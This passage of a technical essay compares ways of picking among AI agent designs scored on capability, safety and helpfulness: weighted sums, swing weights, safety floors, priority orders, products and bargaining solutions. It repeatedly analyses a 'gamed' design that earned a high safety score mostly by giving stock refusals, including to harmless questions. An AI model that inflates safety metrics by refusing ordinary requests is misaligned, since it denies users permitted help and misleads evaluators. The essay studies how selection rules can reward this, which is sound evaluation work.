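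The total is meaningful only under assumptions about units, exchange rates and how the objectives affect each other, and each of these assumptions can be disputed.

**Comparable units.** Capability, safety and helpfulness are all percentages of test questions, but that isn't enough to justify a plain sum, because a point on one may be worth more than a point on another. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual from the British Department for Communities and Local Government for officials comparing policy options, explains the problem. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales both have a stretch from 0 to 100, but a Celsius degree is a bigger change in temperature. Similarly, a point on GPQA is one more science question in a hundred, a point on SaladData is one more safe response to a hundred disguised harmful requests, and there is no reason these should be equally valuable. GPQA's questions also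 have four options each, so guessing scores about 25, and much of the scale below the designs' scores is worth nothing.

**A constant trade-off rate.** The weighted sum gives every point of an objective the same value, wherever it falls on the scale. Suppose a buyer values safety one for one with capability up to a score of 60 and sees no benefit beyond that. The gamed design (31.2 + 60) and the capability-first design (39.2 + 52.0) then tie at 91.2, because the gamed design's entire lead in the equal-weight sum came from safety points above 60. Another buyer might value the last points of safety most. Raising the safety score from 52.0 to 95.2 cuts the share of unsafe responses from 48.0% to 4.8%, a factor of ten, and raising it just 4.3 more points, to 99.5, would cut that share by nearly another factor of ten.

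The additive model that Parnell and Trainor use can accommodate both buyers. It converts each score to a value with its own curve before weighting it:

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the design's score on objective $i$, $v_i$ is the curve for that objective, and the weights add up to 1. This resolves the objection, but the method loses much of its simplicity because the chooser now has to draw a curve for each objective as well as set the weights.

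**No interaction between objectives.** Adding scores also assumes that the value of a score on one objective does not depend on the scores on the others. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this mutual preference independence and illustrates it with a restaurant meal. Most people can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine may well depend on the dish, so they can't score the wines separately from the dishes.

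Two scores can be correlated even when a person's preferences about them are independent. Cars with better interiors tend to cost more, but a buyer can prefer a nicer interior at any price and a lower price with any interior. The downward line that Plaut found is therefore no objection to adding safety and helpfulness scores.

The gamed GPQA design raises a much better objection to the sum. Most people would value a high safety score a lot in a system that answers ordinary questions and very little in one that avoids harm by refusing to answer. If so, the value of scoring 95.2 on safety depends on the helpfulness score, and a sum can't represent that. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, note that the additive form rules out such interactions and call a failure to find truly independent criteria "a serious trap for the unwary analyst".

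A related mistake is to count the same thing twice. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score largely measured whether the agent had completed the task safely. Adding that score to the safety score would have given safety more weight than its weight in the formula. Plaut removed the references to safety from the grading instructions, and the two scores were then almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$).

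The objection about interaction seems the most damaging for choices between capability and safety. Better weights can fix mismatched units, and curves can fix a varying exchange rate, but neither lets the value of one score depend on another. When a very poor score on one criterion can't be offset by the others, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests either rejecting such options at the start or multiplying scores as well as adding them.

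### Swing weighting

Decision analysts' standard answer to the problem of units is to ask for the weights differently. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the key question in a 1976 book that Parnell and Trainor quote: if an option were at its worst on every attribute, and you could improve some of them from worst to best, which would you improve? The answers give *swing weights*, each of which measures the value of a swing from the bottom of a scale to the top.

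The usual alternative is to ask how important each objective is. Parnell and Trainor object that this question is not well defined, because importance weights don't reflect how much the options differ. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasts evenly enough. The family therefore gives even toasting a weight of 15 out of 100 and gives a £12 difference in price a weight of 30. Similarly, safety can be very important and still deserve a low weight if all the options are about equally safe.

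Here is how it might go for the three GPQA designs. The buyer is an invented company that wants an assistant for science students.

1. The company writes down the worst and best scores available: 31.2 to 39.2 for capability, 49.2 to 95.2 for safety, and 49.6 to 86.8 for helpfulness.
2. It imagines a design with the worst score on all three and asks which one it would raise to the best. It chooses helpfulness, because an assistant that fails on half of ordinary questions would soon lose its users. That swing gets 100 points.
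3. It compares the other swings with that one. It judges the 46-point gain in safety to be worth 70% as much and the 8-point gain in capability 40% as much, so they get 70 and 40.
4. It multiplies these weights by the rescaled scores from the table of candidates' ranges and adds up the results. The reported design gets 128, the gamed design 70 and the capability-first design about 66.
5. It checks what the weights imply. Forty points spread over 8 points of capability is 5 for each, and 70 spread over 46 points of safety is about 1.5 for each. One capability point is therefore worth about 3.3 safety points. If the company would not accept that trade, it goes back and changes the weights.

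The gamed design scores 1 on safety and 0 on capability and helpfulness, while the reported design scores 0 on safety, 0.7 on capability and 1 on helpfulness. The gamed design therefore wins only if the safety swing is worth more than the helpfulness swing plus 0.7 times the capability swing. This company's weights are far from meeting this condition. If a buyer gave safety a weight of 100, helpfulness 60 and capability 30, the gamed design would win by 100 to 81.

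Adding up the raw scores amounts to giving the safety swing 100 points, the helpfulness swing 81 and the capability swing 17. Expressing the plain sum in these terms makes its assumptions easier to judge. Some people may hold those priorities, but probably not everyone who adds up the three percentages does.

Swing weights also prevent the reversals that rescaling produced. If the company measured capability from 0 to 100 instead of from 31.2 to 39.2, the swing would be 12.5 times as large and should get 12.5 times the weight. If the company adjusts the weights along with the ranges, the exchange rates and the winner stay the same. The winner can change when people change the ranges but keep the weights, as a researcher does by rescaling the scores and still weighting them equally.

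When several people choose the weights, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that they write their weights down privately before comparing them, and that those who gave the highest and lowest weights explain why. The decision maker or a small group then sets the final weights. If they still disagree, they can continue with two sets of weights, since both may lead to the same choice. Parnell and Trainor also say that the preferred option is often the same across the range of disagreement. For the GPQA designs, colleagues could disagree considerably about capability's weight and still agree on the reported design, provided they all gave helpfulness more weight than safety.

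The method is harder to follow than it looks. Parnell and Trainor, who taught it at the US Military Academy, found that students said they understood swing weights but then went back to judging importance by intuition. It also doesn't solve the problem of interaction. In the GPQA run, safety rises from 49.2 to 95.2 largely because of stock refusals. A buyer asked about that swing will probably picture a system that has learned to recognise harmful requests. If they knew about the refusals, they might give the swing 20 points instead of 70.

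## Thresholds and priority orders

Under a weighted sum, a high enough score on one objective can always make up for a poor score on another. Three other rules restrict this. The epsilon-constraint method sets minimum scores and maximises a single objective among the designs that meet them. Lexicographic choice ranks the objectives and uses a lower-ranked one only to break ties. Satisficing accepts any design that is good enough on every objective.

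### Maximising one objective above a floor

The *epsilon-constraint method*, which *ParetoChat* (2026) credits to Haimes and colleagues in 1971, picks one objective to maximise and sets a floor for each of the others. With capability as the main objective and a safety floor of $\varepsilon$, the rule is

$$\max_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x) \ge \varepsilon$$

The rule never adds capability to safety, so the two scores don't need a common scale. Measuring safety from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 doesn't change which design the rule selects, provided the floor is converted too.

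A safety floor can also select designs that no weighted sum selects. Of three invented designs scoring (90, 20), (55, 50) and (20, 90) on capability and safety, the middle one never has the highest weighted sum, but it is the most capable design that meets any safety floor above 20 and up to 50. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that every undominated design wins under some choice of floors.

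Choosing the most capable design above a safety floor can return a dominated design when two designs tie on capability. Two of AgentBreeder's seven seeds tie for the best MMLU score, at 81.6. The seed that votes over several chains of reasoning scores 22.8 on safety, and the one that generates deliberately varied answers scores 25.8. Both pass a safety floor of 20, so the rule may return the voting seed even though the other dominates it.

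This can happen only when there is a tie in capability. Suppose $y$ dominates the winner $x$. Then $s(y) \ge s(x) \ge \varepsilon$, so $y$ also passes the floor, and $c(y) \ge c(x)$. But $x$ has the highest capability of any design that passes, so the two are equally capable. Ties are quite likely when a test has only 250 questions.

*ParetoChat* gives Mavrotas's remedy of maximising $c(x) + \rho\,s(x)$ instead of $c(x)$, for some small positive $\rho$. On a 250-question test, two different capability scores differ by at least 0.4, and two safety scores differ by at most 100. Any positive $\rho$ below 0.004 therefore breaks ties in favour of safety without overturning a lead in capability.

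*A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) gives a test for whether a design is undominated. The test sets the floors at the design's own scores and maximises each objective in turn. The design is undominated if and only if it has the highest score, alone or tied, every time. With capability and safety as the objectives, the reported GPQA design fails because the capability-first design meets the safety floor of 49.2 and is more capable.

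### Priority orders

*Lexicographic* choice works the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only where the first letters match. With the objectives numbered from most to least important, design $x$ ranks above design $y$ if, for some $k$,

$$f_k(x) > f_k(y) \quad \text{and} \quad f_i(x) = f_i(y) \text{ for every } i < k$$

A dominated design can't rank first under a priority order. If $y$ dominates $x$, then $y$ scores better on the first objective where they differ, so $y$ ranks higher.

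A priority order needs no weights or cut-offs, but the choice here depends entirely on which objective comes first, because none of the top scores is tied. Putting safety first picks the gamed GPQA design, putting capability first picks the capability-first design, and putting helpfulness first picks the reported one. A lead of a single question on the first objective outweighs any difference on the other two.

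Treating close scores as tied is an obvious remedy, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose that safety comes first, that gaps of up to 4 points count as ties, and that three designs have these capability and safety scores: X (60, 50), Y (55, 53) and Z (50, 56). X beats Y on capability because their safety scores tie, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X because it is 6 points safer. Comparing every design with the best safety score avoids the cycle. X is more than 4 points below the best score of 56, so it is eliminated, and Y beats Z on capability. The tolerance then sets a safety floor 4 points below the safest design found.

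### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the term *satisficing* in 1956 for the way people choose when finding the best option is impossible or too costly. The chooser sets an acceptable level $a_i$ for each objective and takes the first design $x$ for which

$$f_i(x) \ge a_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

If nothing qualifies, the chooser keeps looking or lowers the levels.

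Satisficing takes the first design that meets every acceptable level, so it may well return a dominated design. The result also depends on the order in which the search produces designs. If the acceptable levels are 30 for capability and 50 for safety, both the capability-first design and the gamed GPQA design are good enough, and the chooser would take whichever came first. But the search can stop early. An AgentBreeder run scores about 200 new scaffolds, and a satisficer might need to score only a few dozen.

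The term has since become looser. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes its method as satisficing, but it uses the epsilon-constraint method, maximising one reward, such as helpfulness, subject to minimum levels on others, such as harmlessness. A satisficer stops at the first acceptable design, while someone using the epsilon-constraint method has to compare all the acceptable ones.

### The case for a safety floor

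Under an equal-weight sum, a design that loses 30 points of safety and gains 31 points of capability scores higher. The buyer gets the extra capability, but the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the exchange. The main argument for a safety floor is that some losses should not be accepted in exchange for any gain. Engineers already apply such a floor to bridges, comparing prices only among designs that can carry the required load. In machine learning, Yu and colleagues keep safety as an objective, but they cite Achiam and colleagues (2017) and Dai and colleagues (2024) for the view that it is better as a hard constraint than as one term in a reward.

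*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* makes the more practical argument that extra safety points eventually stop being useful. The researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless. The paper concludes that a threshold is not particularly hard to choose in practice.

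That seems too optimistic, because somebody still has to choose the threshold. The experiment does make the choice easier to discuss, since people can argue about "nine in ten responses are harmless" more easily than about "−12".

When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it used a threshold to switch the goal of training rather than to reject finished designs. One model scored responses for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Training used the safety score for prompts that Meta had tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's own safety test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

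### Floors of 50 and 90

Here is how a safety floor works on the three GPQA designs when the chooser maximises capability.

| Safety floor | Designs that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 49.2 | All three | Capability-first |
| Above 49.2, up to 52.0 | Capability-first, gamed | Capability-first |
| Above 52.0, up to 95.2 | Gamed | Gamed |
| Above 95.2 | None | None |

Setting the floor at 50 selects the capability-first design, while raising it to 90 selects the gamed one. The reported design is never chosen, because the capability-first design dominates it.

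The stricter floor does worse here, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on a high minimum score for safety. Of the designs that Rosser and Foerster report from the three runs, only the gamed one scores above 90, and the next highest scores 86.0. A floor of 90 would therefore reject every reported design except the one that earned its score largely by refusing. The argument that some losses should not be traded for other gains concerns actual harm, but a floor can limit only measured harm.

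Setting a cut-off also involves a trade-off, though a less visible one than setting a weight. Raising the floor from 52 to 53 lowers capability by 8 points in the GPQA run, and whoever sets the floor decides whether to accept that loss. A floor of 50 in all three runs would select the reported design for DROP and the most capable designs for MMLU and GPQA, which would reduce the average safety gain from the published 79.4% to 56.9%.

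A safety floor rules out a design that falls just below it, however well the design scores otherwise. The reported GPQA design misses a floor of 50 by two questions out of 250, although it is 29.2 points more helpful than the winner. In the DROP run, a floor of 46 leads to the design with 79.0 for capability and 46.4 for safety. A floor of 47 excludes that design and leads to the safest one instead, which scores 17 points lower on capability. Neither safety score is precise enough to justify such a sharp cutoff.

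Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, a method for tuning agent scaffolds automatically, allow for noise by using a *chance constraint*. A rule of this kind requires a high enough probability that the true score meets the floor:

$$P\big(s(x) \ge \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of being wrong. The rule is statistically sensible, but it worsens the choice among the GPQA designs. Based on the published error bars, the capability-first design has roughly a 70% chance of having a true score above 50, and the reported design about 40%. If the chooser demands 95%, only the gamed design passes, even with a floor of 50. More test questions could settle whether the capability-first design is above the floor, but they would not show that the gamed design also refuses harmless questions.

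The most damaging objection to a floor is that safety above it counts for nothing. With a floor of 50, the capability-first design would beat a design with 38.8 for capability and 90.0 for safety, so the chooser would give up 38 points of safety for one science question. Someone who adopted a floor because they objected to trading safety for capability would still be making that trade above the floor, even for a tiny gain. Yu and colleagues saw a version of this during a search, where a hard constraint left security only 3.3 points higher than no search at all.

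The chooser also has to decide which objective gets the floor. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving the safety parts of a scaffold, puts it on usefulness. It accepts a change only if safety rises and usefulness does not fall below that of the current best scaffold. With GPT-5.5 proposing changes over 20 rounds of search, the average attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the score for usefulness under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 proposing them, the same rule led to a safer but less useful scaffold, at 4.3% and 40.4%. The rule would reject a large gain in safety if it reduced usefulness even slightly, so it suits people who have a working product and don't want to make it less useful.

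### Floors followed by a priority order

A priority order can give some credit for safety above the floor. Jiang and colleagues combine the two in MOAE.

MOAE searches separately for each request. The agent first attempts the task with its ordinary instructions. A language model then rewrites the instructions to improve one of three objectives (task score, trajectory score or safety), and the agent tries again from scratch. With the first attempt, two rounds of three rewrites give seven complete attempts to choose from. The task score is the weighted share of the request's constraints that the attempt satisfied. The trajectory score measures how well the agent used its tools and whether it gathered evidence for its plan. Risk, from 0 to 1, measures how far untrusted text in the tools' results influenced the agent, and safety is 1 minus risk.

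Let $c_0$ be the first attempt and $u_j(c)$ the score of attempt $c$ on objective $j$. An attempt is eligible if

$$u_j(c) \ge u_j(c_0) - \epsilon_j$$

for every objective with a floor, where $\epsilon_j$ is the permitted loss. In the main experiments, task and safety had floors and the permitted loss was zero. Among the eligible attempts, the rule takes the one with the best trajectory score, then breaks ties by safety and then by task score. The first attempt is always eligible, so there is always a winner.

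A rule that combines floors with a priority order cannot select a dominated attempt, because any attempt that dominated the winner would also pass the floors and rank above it.

Jiang and colleagues publish one case in full, a request for a three-day family trip from Columbus to Newark on a budget of $1,200.

| Attempt | Task | Trajectory | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
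| Rewrite 1 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.230 |
| Rewrite 2 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| Rewrite 3 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.300 |
| Rewrite 4 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.230 |
| Rewrite 5 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.300 |
| Rewrite 6 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.200 |

All six rewrites pass both floors. Rewrites 4 and 5 tie for the best trajectory score, and rewrite 4 wins because its risk is lower. Rewrite 6 has the lowest risk but a worse trajectory score, so safety above the floor still matters only in a tie.

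The main test used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, and three models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B-it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Jiang and colleagues report results for the balanced pick made by this rule and for three others, each the best attempt on one objective. All four picks come from the same pool of attempts. The table gives their scores on Qwen3 and, for each model, an equal-weight sum of task, trajectory and safety, calculated from the published scores.

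| Pick | Task (Qwen3) | Trajectory (Qwen3) | Risk (Qwen3) | Sum, Qwen3 | Sum, Gemma | Sum, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.668 | 0.954 | 0.499 | 2.123 | 2.607 | 2.435 |
| Trajectory | 0.561 | 0.995 | 0.499 | 2.057 | 2.518 | 2.444 |
| Safety | 0.497 | 0.933 | 0.129 | 2.301 | 2.500 | 2.373 |
| Balanced | 0.585 | 0.972 | 0.400 | 2.157 | 2.610 | 2.482 |

The equal-weight sum favours the safety pick on Qwen3 and the balanced pick on the other two models. On Qwen3, moving from the balanced pick to the safety pick lowers the task and trajectory scores by a combined 0.127 and raises safety by 0.271. On Gemma, the same move lowers them by a combined 0.255 and raises safety by only 0.145. However, Gemma's balanced pick is only 0.003 ahead of its task pick on the equal-weight sum, which is too close to mean much.

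These scores are averages over 180 separate choices, so no single attempt or set of instructions has the scores in any row. The sums compare four ways of choosing. Picking the highest equal-weight sum for each request separately would give an average total at least as high as any in the table.

The floors also restrict the choice more than is apparent from the averages. On Gemma, the rule returned the first attempt for 79 of the 180 requests, either because no rewrite passed both floors or because none that passed ranked higher. The balanced pick's average trajectory score was 0.974, below the task pick's 0.983, even though the rule puts trajectory first. Choosing by trajectory without floors gives 0.991.

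MOAE applies the preference after the search, so a user can change their mind without running another search, which on Qwen3 uses about 451,000 tokens per request, compared with 59,000 for a single attempt. Jiang and colleagues call the priority order "an application choice" and acknowledge that somebody still has to make it. They also found that scoring the attempts with a different evaluator changed the choice for 14.4% of requests. Because each floor comes from a single attempt, the rule prevents a measured loss on that request but can't guarantee that the new instructions are better on average.

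Basing floors on a starting agent avoids choosing an absolute number, but the floors can be very low if that agent is poor. On Qwen3, for example, the first attempts had an average risk of 0.533. AgentBreeder's simple step-by-step seed scored 31.2 on GPQA and 29.2 on safety. If those scores were the floors, all three GPQA designs would pass, though the gamed design would only match the capability floor. A safety-first priority order would then pick the gamed design. If the floors came from the most capable seed, which scored 32.4, the gamed design would miss the capability floor by three questions, and the same order would pick the capability-first design. The step-by-step seed also scored 86.8 for helpfulness, and adding that to its other two floors would leave only the reported design.

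## Rules that reward balance

In one of Yu and colleagues' runs on BaxBench, a benchmark that asks coding agents to build web backends, the final front had two scaffolds. One wrote working code on 21 of 28 tasks and secure code on 17, while the other managed 20 and 18. Both have a total of 38, but someone who needs code that is both working and secure might prefer the second scaffold because its lower score is higher. Several selection rules share this preference for balance. A rule can rank designs by their lowest score, by the product of their scores, or by how far they fall short of the best scores found. It can also pick a point on the front where moving in either direction loses much more on one score than it gains on the other.

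### The lowest score

The *max-min rule* picks the design whose lowest score is highest:

$$\max_x\; \min_i f_i(x)$$

Yu and colleagues use it to choose the final scaffold from each run. Their main measure counts a task as a success only if the code both works and resists attack, so the success rate can't exceed the lower of the two pass rates.

Like a safety floor, max-min can select designs that no weighted sum selects, such as the (55, 50) design that lies between (90, 20) and (20, 90). It can also return a dominated design when two designs have the same lowest score. In a short run on SecRepoBench, a benchmark of security-sensitive C and C++ code, Yu and colleagues found a first-generation scaffold that scored 70.0% on both functionality and security, and a third-generation scaffold that scored 70.0% on functionality and 76.7% on security. Both have a lowest score of 70.0%, and their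 stated tie-break favours the earlier generation. On these scores, the rule would therefore return the first scaffold, even though the later one is equally functional and more secure. Comparing the second-lowest scores whenever the lowest ones tie would prevent this.

On the raw GPQA scores, max-min picks the capability-first design. Every design's lowest score is its GPQA score, so the rule ranks the designs by capability (39.2, 36.8 and 31.2). Adding helpfulness does not change this. In the DROP and MMLU runs, the same rule picks the reported designs over the most capable ones, by 62.0 to 46.4 and by 84.0 to 54.0. Safety therefore affects the choice in those two runs but not in the GPQA run, only because GPQA is a harder test.

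Yu and colleagues have more reason to compare raw scores, because both of their scores are pass rates on the same tasks. A point on GPQA is much less comparable to a point on SaladData.

The *weighted Tchebycheff* rule, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, is a more flexible version. It measures how far each score falls short of a reference point $z$, multiplies each shortfall by a weight $\lambda_i$, and picks the design whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

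$$\min_x\; \max_i\; \lambda_i\,\big(z_i - f_i(x)\big)$$

If $z$ is better than every design on every objective, then every undominated design wins or ties under some choice of weights. For an undominated design $x$, the weights $1/(z_i - f_i(x))$ make all of its weighted shortfalls equal 1. A design with a smaller maximum would have every weighted shortfall below 1, so it would beat $x$ on every objective, which is impossible because $x$ is undominated.

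The reference point also affects the choice. With equal weights and perfect scores as the reference, the rule is the same as max-min and picks the capability-first GPQA design. If the reference is instead the ideal point, which combines the best scores among the three designs, the rule picks the gamed design. That design is 8.0 points short of the best capability score and matches the best safety score, while the capability-first design is 43.2 points short on safety and the reported design is 46.0 short. The rule still picks the gamed design when helpfulness is included, with a largest shortfall of 37.2 points. Yu and colleagues use the best observed scores as the reference during their search and perfect scores for the final pick. The two references probably differ little on their tests, but they are far apart on GPQA, where the best capability score is 39.2 out of 100.

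### Multiplying the scores

Another way to favour balance is to multiply:

$$\max_x\; \prod_i \big(f_i(x) - d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is a baseline for objective $i$, and the rule considers only designs that reach every baseline. Without that condition, a design that fell below two baselines could appear to do well, because the product of two negative differences is positive. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the same calculation geometrically. Each design and a reference point form opposite corners of a box, and the rule picks the design whose box has the largest volume, which is the product of the box's side lengths.

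With baselines of zero, the results for the GPQA run are as follows.

| Design | Capability × safety | Capability × safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 2,038 | 117,412 |
| Gamed | 2,970 | 147,324 |
| Reported | 1,811 | 157,157 |

The gamed design has the higher product of scores when the rule uses two objectives. When it uses three, the reported design leads by 6.7%. That lead is fragile, because six fewer correct answers on GPQA would have put the reported design behind. If we treat the test scores as independent, sampling error alone could move the ratio of the two designs' products by about 30% either way.

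Multiplying the scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on their units. If a researcher measured safety from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, every product would shrink by the same factor. But the rule assumes that equal proportional changes are worth the same, so halving one score cancels out doubling another. Going from the capability-first design to the gamed one cuts capability by 20% and raises safety by 83%, so the product goes up.

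The ranking also depends on where each scale starts, unlike a ranking by sum. One reasonable starting point for capability is 25, the expected GPQA score from random guessing.

| Baseline | Winner on capability and safety | Winner on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Gamed | Reported |
| 25 for capability, zero for the rest | Capability-first | Reported |
| The step-by-step seed's scores | Capability-first | Reported |

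With a baseline of 25, the gamed design gains only 6.2 points of capability, less than half of the capability-first design's 14.2. The capability-first design wins on two objectives with any capability baseline between 21.6 and 31.2. In the last row, the reported design wins on three objectives by default, because it is the only one that reaches the seed's helpfulness score. It doesn't exceed that score, so its product is zero.

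Multiplying scores only partly answers the main objection to sums, which is that a high safety score is worth little in a system that refuses ordinary questions. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so multiplying scores ranks designs exactly as adding their logarithms would. The rate at which a buyer would trade capability for safety therefore still doesn't depend on helpfulness. A product lowers an unhelpful design's score severely only when its helpfulness is close to the baseline, and the gamed design's helpfulness of 49.6 is well above zero.

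### Nash's bargaining solution

The product has a well-known justification from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two people should expect to reach when they can gain by cooperating and each can refuse. He measured each person's gain from zero, meaning no cooperation, and set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both people.
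- If the two would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- If the situation is the same for both, they gain equally.
- The units in which each person's satisfaction is measured make no difference.

The only solution that meets all of these conditions is the deal with the largest product of gains. The proof is short:

1. Choose the units so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1.
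2. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal could have a product above 1, and lotteries between available deals are available too.
3. All the deals therefore fit inside a square that has one side along the line where gains add up to 2 and that treats both people alike. If every point in the square were available, the equal-gain and no-better-deal conditions would give (1, 1).
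4. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so that is the solution there as well.

Nash gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so their gains have a product of 60 and a total of 17. The highest possible total is 18, which they can reach if Bill gives only the book for the same three things. Jack then gains nothing, so the product is zero and Nash's rule rejects the deal.

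### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky reached a different solution. Kıbrıs explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008) that they objected to the condition about smaller sets and replaced it with *individual monotonicity*. This condition requires that new options never leave a person worse off unless they raise the best outcome someone else could hope for. Nash's solution can violate it.

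Their solution compares each person's gain with the most that person could have gained from any acceptable deal, $a_i$:

$$\max_x\; \min_i\; \frac{f_i(x) - d_i}{a_i - d_i}$$

This rule applies max-min to each objective's share of its best available gain. It is also a Tchebycheff rule that uses the ideal point as its reference and sets the weights from the objectives' ranges.

Kıbrıs compares the two solutions on a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join, over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is $1-t$ and the country's is $\sqrt{t}$. Nash's solution is a tariff of 0.33, which gives the Union 0.67 and the country 0.58. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is a tariff of 0.38, which gives each side 0.62. Their solution gives both sides the same share of their maximum payoff, which is 1 for each, so the payoffs are equal.

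Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that a similar set of conditions leads to a single solution for more than two people, which compares the lowest shares first, then the next lowest, and so on.

When scores are measured from zero, the gamed GPQA design has 80% of the best capability score and 100% of the best safety score. It wins because its lowest share is 80%, compared with 55% for the capability-first design and 52% for the reported design. Including helpfulness reduces the gamed design's lowest share to 57%, but it still wins narrowly. If capability is measured from a baseline of 25, the gamed design has 44% of the best capability gain, and the capability-first design wins with or without helpfulness.

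### Are objectives like bargainers?

Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Capability and safety are scores, so they have no preferences and cannot refuse a deal. Only the decision maker has anything to gain, so the conditions need a separate justification before we can use them to choose a design.

Anyone who wants more of both objectives should avoid dominated designs, and there is a good case that deleting a losing design shouldn't change the winner. The other conditions are harder to defend.

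The condition about units makes sense for two people because there is no obvious way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. But a decision maker can compare a point of capability with a point of safety, for example by swing weighting. A rule that ignores units does not use that judgement, which is an advantage only if the team has no idea how the two compare.

Equal treatment is also doubtful. In Nash's bargaining problem it means that the bargainers are equally skilled, but applied to objectives it assumes that they matter equally, which is for the decision maker to decide. Dropping it leads to a weighted product, in which each gain has an exponent. Somebody has to choose the ratio of the exponents, which is another exchange rate. In a product of capability and safety with zero baselines, the capability-first design beats the gamed one only if capability's exponent is more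 than 2.6 times safety's.

Choosing the baseline is a bigger problem. In a negotiation, the baseline is the outcome if the talks fail. The nearest equivalent for an AI system may be to deploy nothing, which gives zero capability but perfect safety. Every design is worse than that on safety, so there is no bargain to make. The team has to pick another baseline, and in the GPQA run that choice can determine which design is selected.

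Nash's proof also relies on lotteries. With a capability baseline of 25, his solution for capability and safety in the GPQA run randomly sends about 29% of requests to the gamed design and the rest to the capability-first one. A company could build that, but users would probably dislike an assistant that switches at random to a design that refuses unfamiliar questions.

Without lotteries, Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition can fail for their own rule. Suppose the only designs score (50, 80) and (90, 40) on capability and safety, with baselines of zero. Their rule picks the first, whose lower share of the best available scores is 56%, against 50% for the second. Now add a design scoring (90, 55). The best scores are still 90 and 80, and the highest safety available at any required level of capability is the same or higher. The new design's lower share is 69%, so the rule picks it, and safety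 falls from 80 to 55.

The comparison with bargaining is stronger when each score stands for a group of people. If capability measured the benefit to customers and safety measured the protection of outsiders, it would make sense to ask what deal the two groups would accept. For one team weighing two test scores, the bargaining axioms are weak grounds for multiplying them. To justify multiplying, the team would need to believe that the same percentage change in either score is worth the same.

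### Distance to the ideal point

Instead of asking which design is best, a team can ask which one is closest to having the best score on everything. Decision analysts call this *compromise programming*. Kıbrıs credits a family of such rules to Yu in 1973 (a different Yu from the one who studied coding agents). With $z$ as the ideal point, the rule is

$$\min_x \left(\sum_i \big|z_i - f_i(x)\big|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

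The number $p$ sets how much the largest shortfall dominates. At $p = 1$ the rule adds up the shortfalls, which gives the same ranking as adding up the scores. At $p = 2$ it measures straight-line distance, and as $p$ grows it approaches the Tchebycheff rule.

On the raw scores, the gamed GPQA design is closest at $p = 2$, with or without helpfulness. Rescaling each shortfall by the range across the three designs changes the result.

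| Design | Capability shortfall | Safety shortfall | Helpfulness shortfall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| Gamed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Reported | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 |

The reported design is now the closest. It has the worst safety score of the three, but it is the most helpful and not far behind on capability. On capability and safety alone, the capability-first design would be closest. The result also depends on $p$, and few teams could explain why they chose 2 and not 6. On all three objectives, the capability-first design overtakes the reported one once $p$ passes about 5.2, because it is the only design that isn't worst on any objective.

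*TOPSIS*, a popular method from the 1980s, also takes into account the distance from the worst scores. If $D^+$ is a design's distance from the ideal point and $D^-$ its distance from an imaginary design with the worst score on everything, TOPSIS picks the design with the highest value of

$$\frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

With scores rescaled by range and equal weights, TOPSIS ranks the reported design first with 0.54, ahead of the capability-first design with 0.46 and the gamed one with 0.41. But the usual version of TOPSIS divides each score by the square root of the sum of squares for its objective. That version ranks the gamed design first with 0.53, and the reported one gets 0.46.

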